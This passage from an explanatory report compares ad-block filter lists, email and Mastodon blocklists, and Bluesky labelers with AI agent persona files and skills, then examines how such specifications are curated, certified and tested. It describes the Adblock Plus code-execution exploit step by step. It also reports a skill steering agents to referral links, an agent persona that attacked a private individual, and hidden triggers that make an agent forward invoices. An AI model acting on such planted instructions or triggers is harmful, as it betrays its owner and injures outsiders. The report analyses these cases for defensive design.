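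The systems differ greatly in size. According to the *Ad-blocking report 2026* from eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, over one billion people, or 30% of internet users, use ad blockers. The figures for Mastodon and Bluesky come from The Next Web's *Mastodon adds email newsletters*.

| System | What a listing does | Who chooses the list | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter lists | Blocks a request or hides part of a page | The person using the ad blocker | Over 1 billion users |
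| Email blocklists | Flags a sending address | The mail server's operator | Billions of mailboxes, according to Spamhaus |
| Mastodon blocklists | Cuts off or limits a whole server | The server's administrator | About 735,000 monthly users |
| Bluesky labelers | Tags a post or account | Each user, apart from Bluesky's own labeler | 44.8 million registered users |

With email and Mastodon, the list usually affects other people besides the person who chooses it. The same is true when a garden shop chooses a value specification for an agent that answers customers.

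### Who does the judging

Anyone can publish a filter list, but four people maintain the EasyList lists. According to the EasyList site, they are Fanboy, MonztA, Khrin and Yuki2718, with help from a large forum. Most people who rely on these four never chose them, because they installed an ad blocker whose developer had already turned on EasyList.

Maintainers add rules more readily than they remove them. On a sample of 10,000 websites, about 90% of EasyList's rules for blocking requests had no benefit, though some of those rules may matter on other sites. An owner who adds a line to AGENTS.md after every mistake will accumulate similar clutter. Outdated instructions can still influence an agent, whereas unused filter rules mostly take up memory.

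Most Mastodon administrators don't reveal whom they block. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,807 servers with at least ten active users and found that only 364 (20%) published their blocklists. Of the 169 that also gave reasons, 70% mentioned spam and 50% harassment. But 24% mentioned Facebook or its owner Meta, and many of those administrators were probably objecting to a company rather than responding to abuse.

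Curators of shared lists try to avoid depending on one person's opinion by counting votes. One popular list, Seirdy's Tier-0, includes a server if at least 15 of 27 source lists block it. As with scanners, this is a strong safeguard only if the sources judge independently. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a particular harmless server. The chance that at least 15 do so independently is

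∑ₖ₌₁₅²⁷ C(27, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹

or about five in a billion. If all 27 copied the same original list, the chance would be 10% again. Administrators do import each other's lists, and many follow the same hashtag for reporting bad servers, so the true figure must be somewhere in between. Outsiders can't estimate it, because Seirdy doesn't identify the source lists. A registry that counted how many other registries had approved a skill would have the same problem.

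A vote also reflects who takes part. The nonprofit IFTAS, which supports volunteer moderators, compiles a blocklist called CARIAD from the blocking decisions of large, established Mastodon servers. It warns that the list favours the views of "white or global north service providers" and that large services prefer to stay connected to other servers, though they block small servers more readily than big ones. A longtime Mastodon user told Zhang and colleagues that the list would therefore not protect Black, Asian and trans communities.

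CARIAD also includes Meta's social network Threads, because so many administrators have blocked it. Someone who imports the list to keep out spammers will cut her members off from a network with over 450 million monthly users, unless she makes an exception first. IFTAS warns about this above the download link.

On Bluesky it can even be unclear whether a person made the judgement behind a label. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) counted 18.3 million labels from the company's own service in 2025. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) used labels from the same service as a standard for testing language models, so it mattered whether people had applied them. The paper concluded that people probably had, because the labels appeared after long and inconsistent delays. This inference is reasonable, but a slow automated queue could produce similar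 delays.

### Mistakes and appeals

One June, visitors to the car marketplace Autotrader UK began complaining that they couldn't see any cars. Digiday's *‘Just four dudes’* reports that staff had to investigate to discover that only people with ad blockers were affected, because an EasyList rule was hiding dealers' listings. The complaints had alerted the company to the problem. If a popular purchasing skill told agents to avoid a supplier, the supplier would see only a drop in orders, which would look the same as weak demand.

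Blocking a whole server disconnects many people who have done nothing wrong. *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (2021) studied servers running Pleroma, another fediverse program, and found that only 4.2% of the users on blocked servers had shared harmful posts. The blocks were not necessarily mistakes, since other administrators may have little choice when a server's own administrator ignores complaints about those users.

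Evidence of benefits is harder to find. *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024) compared accounts affected by 7,445 server blocks with similar accounts elsewhere. Activity fell on the blocked servers but not on the servers that blocked them, and the study found no evidence that posts became less toxic on either side. A block meant to stop harassers from reaching their targets can still succeed without making posts less toxic.

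All the fediverse blocklists that Gehl studied have some way to appeal. An appeal to The Bad Space, a list compiled from the blocks of ten administrators, involves an interview with the blocked server's administrator and then a vote. IFTAS usually handles appeals within three business days and charges nothing, but the appeal must be in English and come from an address at the blocked domain. An ordinary member of a blocked server therefore can't appeal, even though the block cuts her off too.

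The result of a successful appeal also has to reach everyone who used the list. An administrator who imported a file last year will keep the mistaken block until she removes it, whereas a subscription can deliver the correction automatically. IFTAS's founder, Jaz-Michael King, told Gehl that an organisation that advises people to cut off others also has a duty to tell them when to reverse that decision. This is a good argument for subscriptions, despite the danger that a publisher will misuse automatic updates. An agent program could reduce that danger by lifting withdrawn restrictions immediately and holding new instructions for approval, though it would need to ask before lifting a restriction that protected somebody's money or safety.

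Some disputes over blocklists are about the publisher's power more than the list's accuracy. In 2007 Spamhaus asked nic.at, which registers Austrian domain names, to cancel several domains it said criminals were using to steal bank details. When nic.at refused on legal grounds, Spamhaus put the registry's own mail server on its blocklist for several days, although the registry was not a spammer. The listing put pressure on nic.at because so many other mail servers followed Spamhaus's judgements. A widely installed value specification could give its publisher similar leverage over any company that agents deal with.

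### Paid exceptions

Adblock Plus lets through adverts that meet rules on size, placement and labelling, under a programme called Acceptable Ads that eyeo has run since 2011. Large advertising businesses pay to take part, usually 30% of the additional revenue, although eyeo says about nine in ten participants pay nothing. Adblock Plus turns the programme on by default, according to uBlock Origin's project page, but users can turn it off.

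The programme pays for a free product and gives websites some income from people who would otherwise see no adverts. Many users may be happy with that. However, eyeo earns more when more of its paying customers' adverts get through, so it has an interest in lenient rules. A separate committee has set the criteria since 2017, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because eyeo still collects the fees.

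The programme is much more defensible than money-radar, the ClawHub skill that made agents recommend products through its publisher's referral links, because eyeo discloses the arrangement and lets users turn it off. But people install an ad blocker to stop adverts, and many probably never look at the settings. A better default for a skill that earns commission would be to leave the paid preference off until the installer turns it on. That would cost publishers money, and some might then charge for the skill or stop maintaining it.

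### A filter rule that could run code

In July 2018 Adblock Plus gave filter-list authors a new option, *$rewrite*, which redirected a browser's request to another address on the same site. The developers meant it for adverts that play before videos. They knew it could be dangerous, so they did not let it redirect requests that the browser classified as scripts.

Nine months later the researcher Armin Sebastian found a way around the restriction. armin.dev's *Adblock Plus filter lists may execute arbitrary code in web pages* (2019) demonstrates the attack on Google Maps:

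1. Google Maps requests a piece of code as though it were ordinary data and then runs it, so the ban on redirecting scripts does not apply.
2. A malicious filter rule redirects the request to Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" search, which Adblock Plus allows because it is on the same site.
3. The search forwards the request to its top result, a page that the attacker controls.
4. Google Maps runs the code from that page as its own.

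Gmail and Google Images met the same conditions. The affected ad blockers, which had more than 100 million users, were Adblock Plus, AdBlock and uBlock (not uBlock Origin). A list's operator could have sent the malicious rule only to particular internet addresses and replaced it soon afterwards, so someone who checked the public list might never have seen it.

The company responded within hours. Dornheim (2019), in *Potential vulnerability through the URL rewrite filter option*, wrote that Adblock Plus vets the people who write its default lists and had found no abuse of the option in common lists. The company decided to remove the option anyway, but keep redirects to harmless files inside the extension. Google closed Sebastian's report as "Intended Behavior" because it considered the extensions responsible. By 29 April all three ad blockers had fixed the flaw.

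People had subscribed to lists of adverts to hide. A software update then let list maintainers redirect requests, without subscribers having to agree to anything new. No one seems to have used this ability in an attack, but the case shows how much power a list can gain without its subscribers noticing. An agent's owner is in a similar position when she connects a new email account, because every skill she has already installed can now influence what the agent does with her mail.

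### Rules reserved for trusted lists

uBlock Origin was not vulnerable, because its maintainer had rejected the *$rewrite* option over concerns about security and performance. In 2023 it added powerful rules of its own, but did not make them available to every list. According to the developer Raymond Hill's notes, a new rule for redirecting requests had to come from a trusted source, which meant uBlock Origin's own lists or rules the user had written. It could also change only the part of the address after the site's name. The program rejects any rule that fails either test. Certain scriptlets, which are small ready-made programs that a rule can run on a page, also require a trusted source.

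That October, a test version of uBlock Origin stopped treating the user's own rules as trusted by default and added a warning about copying rules from untrusted sources. The likely reason is that people paste in rules they find on forums, and the program can't distinguish these from rules the user wrote. The same problem arises when someone copies a persona from a website into SOUL.md.

AdGuard, another ad blocker, similarly restricts its most dangerous rules, but allows them in users' own rules and in any list the user installs as trusted. uBlock Origin users can also extend trust to other lists. One person in the forum thread *µBlock, a lean and fast blocker* posted a setting that appears to do this for EasyList and AdGuard's lists. A later uBlock Origin release fixed a bug that mistakenly gave trust to outside lists.

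Agent programs could apply the same principle to the actions they control. Any skill could suggest how to compare quotes, but only a skill from a source the owner trusts could edit SOUL.md, create a scheduled task or post publicly. Most skills would still work under these limits, and the owner would have to deliberately decide whether to allow the few that need more permissions.

As with browser permissions, this principle is much harder to apply to preferences. A filter rule has a fixed syntax, so uBlock Origin can recognise a powerful rule and reject it before it takes effect. Preferences written in English have no such syntax. "Prefer suppliers that deliver within a day" looks harmless, but if only one local supplier can do that, it has the same effect as naming that supplier. Publishers could put preferences into separate fields, as Soul Spec does with safety laws, and a program could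 then ignore those fields in untrusted files. But the program couldn't stop a publisher from writing another preference into the prose.

### When maintainers stop

Running a shared list is often unpaid work, and often unpleasant because somebody has to look at the abuse. It can also be expensive. In March 2025 IFTAS (2025) announced that it was closing most of its services, including its Bluesky labeler, for lack of funding. CARIAD survived, but its web service later broke down. IFTAS's *Deprecation notice CARIAD Domain Observatory transition* (2026), published in July, told administrators that "it is broken, you should stop using it". IFTAS replaced the service with files listing servers at 51%, 66% and 80% agreement, and administrators had to point any automatic scripts to the new location. Those who missed the notice could have gone on thinking their blocks were up to date.

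An abandoned list can also fail much more visibly. ORDB, an email blocklist, closed in December 2006, but many mail servers kept querying it. In March 2008 it began listing every address on the internet, which forced the remaining users to notice. Their servers rejected legitimate mail along with spam until they removed ORDB from their settings.

Anyone who installs a specification that relies on an outside source should know what the agent will do if the source disappears. If the source is a list of unsafe suppliers, it is probably sensible for the agent to keep using its last copy for a month. But if the agent fetches instructions from the source and obeys them, it should stop and tell the owner, because a stranger may have bought the expired domain. An expiry date in the file would help in both cases. If nobody has confirmed by that date that the specification is still maintained, the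 agent program can ask the owner whether to keep it.

### Middleware

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2020 to make this kind of subscription a normal part of large social networks. They called the services middleware because each such service would sit between the platform and the user. A Facebook user, for example, could choose a newspaper, a church or a university to rank and filter the posts she sees, and Facebook would have to allow it. Fukuyama's main concern was political power. He compared the platforms' control over what people see to a loaded weapon left on a table, which is dangerous whatever the person currently sitting there intends.

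Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford who is sympathetic to the idea, set out several practical problems in *Making Middleware Work* (2021). The hardest is privacy. To filter a user's feed, a service may need to read posts that her friends shared only with her, and those friends never agreed to that. Facebook had already faced a similar scandal when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained people's data through their friends.

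One way to protect users' privacy is to limit middleware to public posts, as Bluesky's labelers mostly do, though this leaves the platform to moderate private groups. Another is to send the rules to the user rather than the user's data to the service. Filter lists work this way, so EasyList's maintainers don't need to know which pages anyone visits. A persona file or a skill can have the same advantage if it runs entirely on the owner's machine, but a skill that sends each request to the publisher's server for advice loses it.

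Keller's second objection is cost. Moderators need to understand slang, politics and local languages, and fifty services covering the same network may pay for the same work fifty times. Fukuyama's group suggested that platforms share their advertising revenue with middleware providers, which would probably require a law. The record of voluntary lists supports Keller's objection. EasyList relies on four people, IFTAS ran out of money, and Adblock Plus found a steady income by charging advertisers. Services could share the cost of gathering facts, such as which servers send spam, and compete only on what to do about them. Labels already allow this, because two users can subscribe to the same labeler and give its labels opposite effects.

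Other critics worry about fragmentation. If people choose services that share their opinions, they may never see an accurate correction of something they believe. Supporters reply that platforms already personalise feeds, and that middleware is meant to spread out the power to select content, not to eliminate false beliefs. This reply is partly persuasive, but it means accepting that some users will choose badly. Experience with blocklists also suggests that most people don't choose at all. EasyList and Bluesky's own labeler reach most of their users by default, so a market with hundreds of services could still be dominated by one or two.

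Middleware also depends on the company whose platform it runs on. Gehl notes that Block Party, a tool for blocking harassers, stopped supporting Twitter in 2023 after Twitter raised the price of access. On 31 August 2026 Google removed the last extensions built on its older rules, including uBlock Origin, from the Chrome Web Store. Chrome users had chosen their filter lists, but Google decided whether the program that applied them could stay in the store. OpenClaw's users are protected from this problem because it is open source, but people who run an agent inside a company's product are not.

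### Policies written for moderation models

Until recently, a community that wanted a machine to apply its own rules needed thousands of labelled examples to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two models that instead read a written policy and reason about how it applies to each item. OpenAI wrote that developers can write the policy themselves or take it from other sources, so these models can, by design, apply a stranger's values. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a version in which the policy becomes the system message and the reply ends with VIOLATION or SAFE.

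OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the expert labels for every policy. Both did better than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger OpenAI model of the time. The test is a demanding one. If a model is right about each policy with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it is right about all *k* with probability

*P*(all correct) = *a*ᵏ

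A model that is 95% accurate on each of five policies gets all five right only 77% of the time. A site that combines policies from several publishers should therefore expect more mistakes than the results for any single policy suggest.

On a public test of chatbot conversations, the new models did slightly worse than gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every post takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI itself uses a smaller, faster model to pick out the posts that need a closer look. A borrowed policy then applies only to the posts this model selects, so changing the policy cannot catch posts the model misses.

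These models remained available in 2026. According to its information page in August, the larger model, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, fits on a single high-end graphics processor and interprets whatever policy its user provides. A medium-sized website could run it, but most volunteers with a small server could not.

Libraries of policies have begun to appear too. OpenAI published a set on teenagers' safety as text files that a developer can pass straight to the model, under a licence that allows anyone to change and redistribute them. ROOST, a nonprofit that worked with OpenAI on the release, emphasises in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that organisations don't have to adopt OpenAI's rules. But a small team with a deadline will often take the policy that already exists. If OpenAI's policies become the usual starting point, they could have an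 influence like EasyList's.

Borrowed policies also carry local assumptions. The garden forum's rule bans offering invasive plants for sale. In Britain, that would include Japanese knotweed, which gardeners dread, but in parts of Japan people eat its young shoots as a spring vegetable. A Japanese forum that adopted a British policy could lose ordinary posts about food. Anyone reading a filter list would at least see "knotweed" on its own line. If the policy contains only the phrase "invasive plants", the model has to determine which plants count, and the result may depend on where most of its training text came from.

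A moderation policy is, however, much easier to test than a persona. The forum's owner can run the old and new policies on the same 1,000 past posts and read only those where the verdicts differ. If 3% differ, she has 30 posts to read, and she will learn more clearly from them what she would be agreeing to than from the policy's wording. She should include posts in every language her members use.

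The same kind of model can check an agent's work before it reaches anyone else. If a separate model had checked every outgoing post against a rule banning accusations about named private people, it might have stopped MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, even with the agent's persona file unchanged. The checker would have to run where the agent couldn't edit the checker's policy. If the owner had downloaded that policy from a library, she would be relying on yet another stranger's rules to restrain the agent.

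## Curation and certification: who vouches for a specification

Most people who install a persona file or a skill will never test it, so they rely on somebody else's judgement. In late 2026 they could get it in four ways. An open registry accepts almost anything and attaches warnings to whatever looks dangerous. A curated directory lists only what its operator has approved. Some platforms verify publishers' identities but don't judge their files. An independent certifier tests a product against a published standard.

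| Arrangement | Who decides | Who usually pays | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open registry with warnings | Automated scanners | The registry | Harmful files get through, or users stop reading the warnings |
| Curated directory | The directory's reviewers | The company that runs it | Reviewers favour the company's interests or their own tastes |
| Verified publisher | Whoever checks identities | The platform | A real, named publisher releases a bad file |
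| Independent certifier | An outside auditor | The company that wants the certificate | The auditor goes easy on its customers |

### What the badges meant in late 2026

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* criticises the big community marketplaces for requiring no security review before publication. ClawHub had partly fixed this by November. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, users can't find a new release in search or install it until it passes automated checks.

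ClawHub also has a command that verifies a skill. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, a version passes if it has an automatically generated summary, moderators have not blocked it as malware, and ClawScan rated it clean. Findings from the other scanners appear as supporting evidence but do not change the result. "Verified" therefore means that one language-model reviewer found nothing wrong, and a person may never have read the file. A separate badge marks official publishers, but ClawHub does not treat it as an endorsement of their packages.

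Publishers cannot use "certified", "verified" or 14 similar words as topic labels on ClawHub. A false claim of approval in a skill's description would break the rule in OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* against misleading users about security, but enforcement depends on someone noticing the claim. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) lists invented certifications and endorsements among the ways to attack an agent's choice of skill. The Maryland experiments, in which agents preferred skills with boastful descriptions, suggest that such false claims could work.

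According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the company leaves the assessment of skills to three outside security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, whose reports are public. The site hides skills flagged as malicious from search and the leaderboard, but anyone with a direct link can still install them after a warning.

Curated directories are far smaller than open marketplaces. Anthropic's *Add new capabilities to Claude* showed 539 plugins in November, while LobeHub, an open marketplace, had about 288,000 skills in May, according to *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*. Anthropic scans every version of a plugin, and by default one of its reviewers has to publish each version that passes. The initial validation applies to a single commit, so a publisher who changes the code has to validate it again. Some plugins also carry an "Anthropic Verified" badge, which Anthropic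 says reflects an additional quality and safety review that can't check everything.

Anthropic uses "Verified" differently for connectors, which link Claude to outside services. It has tested a Verified connector's tools and found that the connector met the directory's policy at the time. The company says this "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes an "OpenAI Verified" badge for plugins from selected developers that OpenAI has reviewed for quality, reliability and usefulness. Organisations are still supposed to do their own security review. For an ordinary listing, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires a verified identity. If the plugin connects to an outside server, the developer must also supply five test cases in which it should act and three in which it should not. Plugins that contain only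 skills must pass automated scans but need no test cases. These plugins consist mostly of instructions, so they are where test cases would reveal most about values. Updates to skills need a new upload and review, while an outside server's tools can change after automated checks alone.

Publisher verification is the narrowest form of certification. GitHub gives its Marketplace badge to organisations that have proved they own their web domain, confirmed an email address and required two-factor login. GitHub warns that it does not inspect their code. ClawHub lets plugin publishers tie a package to one GitHub repository, and its staff settle disputes over names, as OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* explains. These checks could have exposed the look-alike organisation behind the Paperclip copies, but they could not expose a harmful file from a publisher who used their real name.

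The nearest thing to independent certification is AIUC-1, a standard for whole AI agents. Sensiba, an audit firm, describes a review of the agent's code, configuration and logs, followed by thousands of adversarial prompts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says testers repeat the attacks every quarter. BSI, the British standards organisation, audits companies' operational controls for the scheme. Sensiba sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Sensiba and BSI both market their audits to the companies seeking certification. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* observes that new certifications start as claims and must earn credibility.

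AIUC-1 covers an agent as its vendor supplies it. It would not cover a garden shop's OpenClaw agent after the owner added a stranger's persona and six skills. No equivalent certificate seems to exist for a single specification.

### What a certificate could honestly claim

A certifier can't honestly call a persona safe in general, because its effect depends on the model. It can say that this exact text, on this model version, passed these tests. A certificate for plant-order might look like this:

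| Item | Invented entry | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Version 1.3, with a fingerprint of the whole folder | Somebody edits any file in it |
| Model | One dated version of one model | The developer updates the model, or the owner switches |
| Agent program | OpenClaw 2.0 with its default files and no other skills | The owner adds a persona or another skill |
| Limits | 300 orders over £100, none placed without approval | Real orders differ from the tested ones |
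| Preferences | Peat-free share of compost orders rose from 30% to 80% | Prices or suppliers differ from the tested ones |
| Circumstances | November 2026, second attempt, publisher paid | The certificate expires |

The certificate's entry for limits can be a pass or a fail, but the entry for preferences is only a measurement, which a certifier with no opinion about peat can make as well as anyone. Keeping the entries separate lets people who disagree about compost use the same certificate.

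One reason for the expiry date is an attack Badhe and Tiwari describe, in which someone replaces a repaired skill with an older version that has a known flaw. The older version's signature is genuine, and its certificate would be too. A certifier therefore also has to withdraw certificates, through the same kind of list that would recall a harmful skill.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

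Suppose the agent breaks the approval rule on a fraction *p* of orders, and each test is an independent draw from the orders it will meet in use. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that 300 clean tests leave plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The certifier can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, a run this clean would happen at most about one time in 20. A rate just under 1% would still mean about 10 failures in 1,000 actions, which is tolerable when an agent is choosing compost but far too many when it is deleting files.

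| Tests, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Expected failures in 1,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 632 |
| 8 | 31% | 312 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

The first two rows correspond to the three negative test cases that OpenAI asks for and the full set of eight. These tests are a sensible check that a plugin works at all, but they can't support any estimate of how often it fails, because the developer writes them and is told to run the positive ones before submitting.

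It is easy to write tests that aren't independent. If a certifier rewords each of 30 scenarios ten times, and the agent always treats the ten versions alike, the 300 tests count as only 30, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 9.5%.

Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A file that fails on 1% of orders has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests by luck. If its publisher submits 20 slightly different versions and the certifier tests each one afresh, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The certificate above therefore records the number of attempts.

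The calculation fails if the file contains a hidden trigger. Suppose plant-order works correctly until an order contains a certain product code, then forwards the shop's invoices to a stranger. If none of the tests include that code, 300,000 clean runs would not reveal the problem. But a trigger in a text file must appear in the file or on a page it fetches, so a careful reader has a chance of finding it. Besides running tests, a certifier should therefore read every line and refuse files that take instructions from outside pages. Even then, a reader could mistake a line such as "skip confirmations during the spring rush" for ordinary business advice, though it suspends the approval rule for a whole season.

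The inference also doesn't hold for a new model, because the 300 results describe the old one. Rerunning an automated test set takes fairly little work, so a certifier could do it whenever a developer releases a new version. If an agent switches between models, as in the MJ Rathbun case, its owner would need results for all of them.

### Why a seal can attract the wrong publishers

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) why markets can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. In his simplest example, the quality *x* of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every sale would benefit both sides. But buyers can't see *x*. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers will then pay at most 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*, which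 is less than *p* at any price, so no cars are sold.

Most skills are free, so quality declines because publishers put in less effort, not because prices fall. A publisher who spends a week testing a skill gets the same kind of listing as one who spends ten minutes, and downloads may go to whichever skill has the bolder description. Careful publishers then have less reason to keep testing thoroughly. A trust seal is meant to correct this by showing buyers which products are good.

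Certified websites can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) compared websites that had bought a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that hadn't. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam and unwanted software, which isn't the same as testing for good privacy practice. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were rated untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so the problem was probably TRUSTe's standard rather than seals in general. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times.

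A badge separates good publishers from bad ones only if earning it is worthwhile for the good and not for the bad. If *B* is the benefit of having the badge and *c* is the cost of qualifying,

*c*(honest) < *B*(honest) and *c*(dishonest) > *B*(dishonest)

A flat fee and a form burden honest and dishonest publishers about equally. A dishonest publisher may gain more from the certification badge, and so be more eager to apply, because it has no good reputation to rely on. Secret tests mainly burden publishers whose files would fail them, as would a deposit that the publisher loses if its file turns out to be harmful.

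The big AI companies avoid Edelman's problem by not letting publishers apply for their top badges. OpenAI works with developers it selects, and Anthropic automatically selects connectors for closer review if they look highly useful to Claude users. This stops a dishonest publisher from simply buying a badge, but it also leaves a careful volunteer with a niche skill no sure way to earn one. A plugin's usefulness to a company's customers is also a poor guide to its safety.

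### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that compete to find better ways of achieving them. It requires each AI company to buy the services of one of these regulators, checks the regulators' results, and can withdraw their licences.

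Private regulation is attractive for its speed and expertise. Legislators would not have to know how to test a skill, and a private regulator could change its methods every month. For purchasing skills, the government might set a target of unauthorised spending on fewer than one order in 1,000, and licensed certifiers would design the tests.

One objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Issuers paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark reply that the regulators they propose would have to satisfy the government as well as their clients, and would lose their licences if their clients kept missing the target.

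That reply depends on the government noticing failures, and evidence from pollution auditing suggests this can be made to work. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

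How regulators are paid matters, though. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled regulatory markets mathematically and found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies learn to behave just well enough to suit the regulator's level of effort. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have caught.

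Regulatory markets suit limits with an agreed answer, because a second certifier can check the result by rerunning 300 orders, just as a second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again. They offer little help with preferences, such as whether a shop ought to prefer peat-free compost, because certifiers can't settle those by measurement. Someone would also have to pay for testing free files, most likely the registries or the companies that sell agents.

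### Safety minimums and taste

Directories already exclude lawful software for reasons other than safety. Anthropic's policy bans hidden or encoded instructions, standing instructions fetched from outside, and descriptions that don't match what the software does. It also excludes software that transfers money, most image generators and anything that carries advertising. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid concealed behaviour, but also require plugins to suit users as young as 13 and ban the sale of tobacco, gambling services and pepper spray. Under the guidelines, a plugin should also do something that OpenAI's products don't already do. This spares users duplicates, but it also protects OpenAI's features from competition.

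ClawHub bans explicit sexual content but has no rule about a file's moral or political slant. Anthropic's and OpenAI's directory rules don't directly address slant either, though both incorporate the companies' general usage policies. Plant-order might fail Anthropic's rule against executing financial transactions, even if it fully disclosed its compost preference. MJ Rathbun's persona might fail OpenAI's age requirement because of its swearing, before anyone considered its instruction "Don't stand down".

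There is a good case for letting curators exclude lawful values they dislike. A curated list is a recommendation, and a Catholic school's selection of tutoring personas would be useless if it had to include everything the law allows. The case weakens when one or two directories reach most users, because exclusion then comes close to a ban. Publishers may also tone down their specifications to please the curators, and users can't see what has been left out.

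Which side is right depends mostly on whether people can easily get the file elsewhere, and at present they generally can. Claude users can add an unlisted connector if they have its address, and anyone can paste text into an OpenClaw agent's SOUL.md. People have less choice at work, where administrators can decide which plugins ChatGPT offers to staff. An employer has a stronger claim to that power than a directory does, since the agents act in the employer's name. Anthropic offers organisations a milder control, a scan of uploaded skills that still lets users run doubtful ones after acknowledging a warning.

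One way to tell a minimum safety rule from a matter of taste is to ask whether people who hold the disputed values would still want the rule. A socialist and a conservative both have reason to want hidden instructions removed from the files they install, but neither would trust the other to enforce a ban on "extreme" politics.

This test is incomplete because it considers only installers, some of whom want agents that harm other people. The minimum also needs rules that protect outsiders. These rules should describe conduct, such as publishing accusations about a private individual, rather than attitudes such as aggression, because testers can check conduct but readers differ on what counts as "too aggressive".

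If a file fails the minimum standard, its publisher should get a reason, the evidence and an appeal to somebody outside the registry. For matters of taste, the registry need only label its recommendations as its own selection. Today's appeals fall short of outside review because both companies hear appeals against their own decisions. Anthropic also allows only one appeal per decision on a plugin.

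### One default or many

A community can test a single default persona more thoroughly than many separate ones. With 30,000 test runs, it could show that one persona file has a failure rate below about 0.01%. If it divided those runs among 100 personas, each would get 300, enough to show only a rate below about 1%. A shared default also gets more readers, and anyone who finds a mistake in it can fix it for everyone.

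But if everyone uses the same file, everyone's agent may fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a new kind of scam message reaches 10,000 agents. If they all share a well-tested default with a 1% chance of falling for it, there is a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of 10,000, so the expected number is 100. If the agents instead use different, less tested files, each with an independent 2% chance of failure, the expected number doubles to 200, but more than 300 victims is extremely unlikely.

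The better choice depends on how the damage adds up. If each victim loses £50 and there is no further harm, the shared default halves the expected loss. If the damage grows with the square of the number of victims, perhaps because they all order from the same supplier or overwhelm the same bank, the shared default is about 25 times worse on average. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the disruption to airlines and hospitals was much worse than 8.5 million isolated crashes would have caused.

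Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that relying on the same algorithm can do harm even without a sudden failure. In their model, two firms hire from the same candidates, and each can use a shared algorithm or its own judgement. The algorithm is more accurate, so each firm does better by adopting it whatever the other does. Yet when both adopt it, their hires can be worse on average than if both had used their own judgement. The second firm then takes the next name on a list the first firm has already used, whereas its own judgement would bring new information and may spot somebody the algorithm underrated.

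The result doesn't apply to every kind of agent. Two garden shops can buy the same compost without depriving each other, so sharing a purchasing skill does them little harm. The model fits better when many agents compete for something scarce, such as the best applicants for a job or the last flats to rent in a city.

Agents with different files may also be less varied than they seem. Ten thousand different personas running on three models will share many of those models' weaknesses, so the independent 2% in the example is too optimistic. A reasonable compromise is for agents to share thoroughly tested rules about spending approval and attacks on strangers, while their owners choose different files for tone, suppliers and politics. Releasing changes to the shared rules to a few hundred agents before the rest would limit the damage from a bad update.

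A dominant certifier can create its own monoculture, because publishers will write files to pass its tests and every certified file may share whatever weakness those tests miss. Registries could ask for certificates from two certifiers that write their tests separately, which would cost publishers more but make a shared weakness less likely.

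## Legal responsibility and public standards

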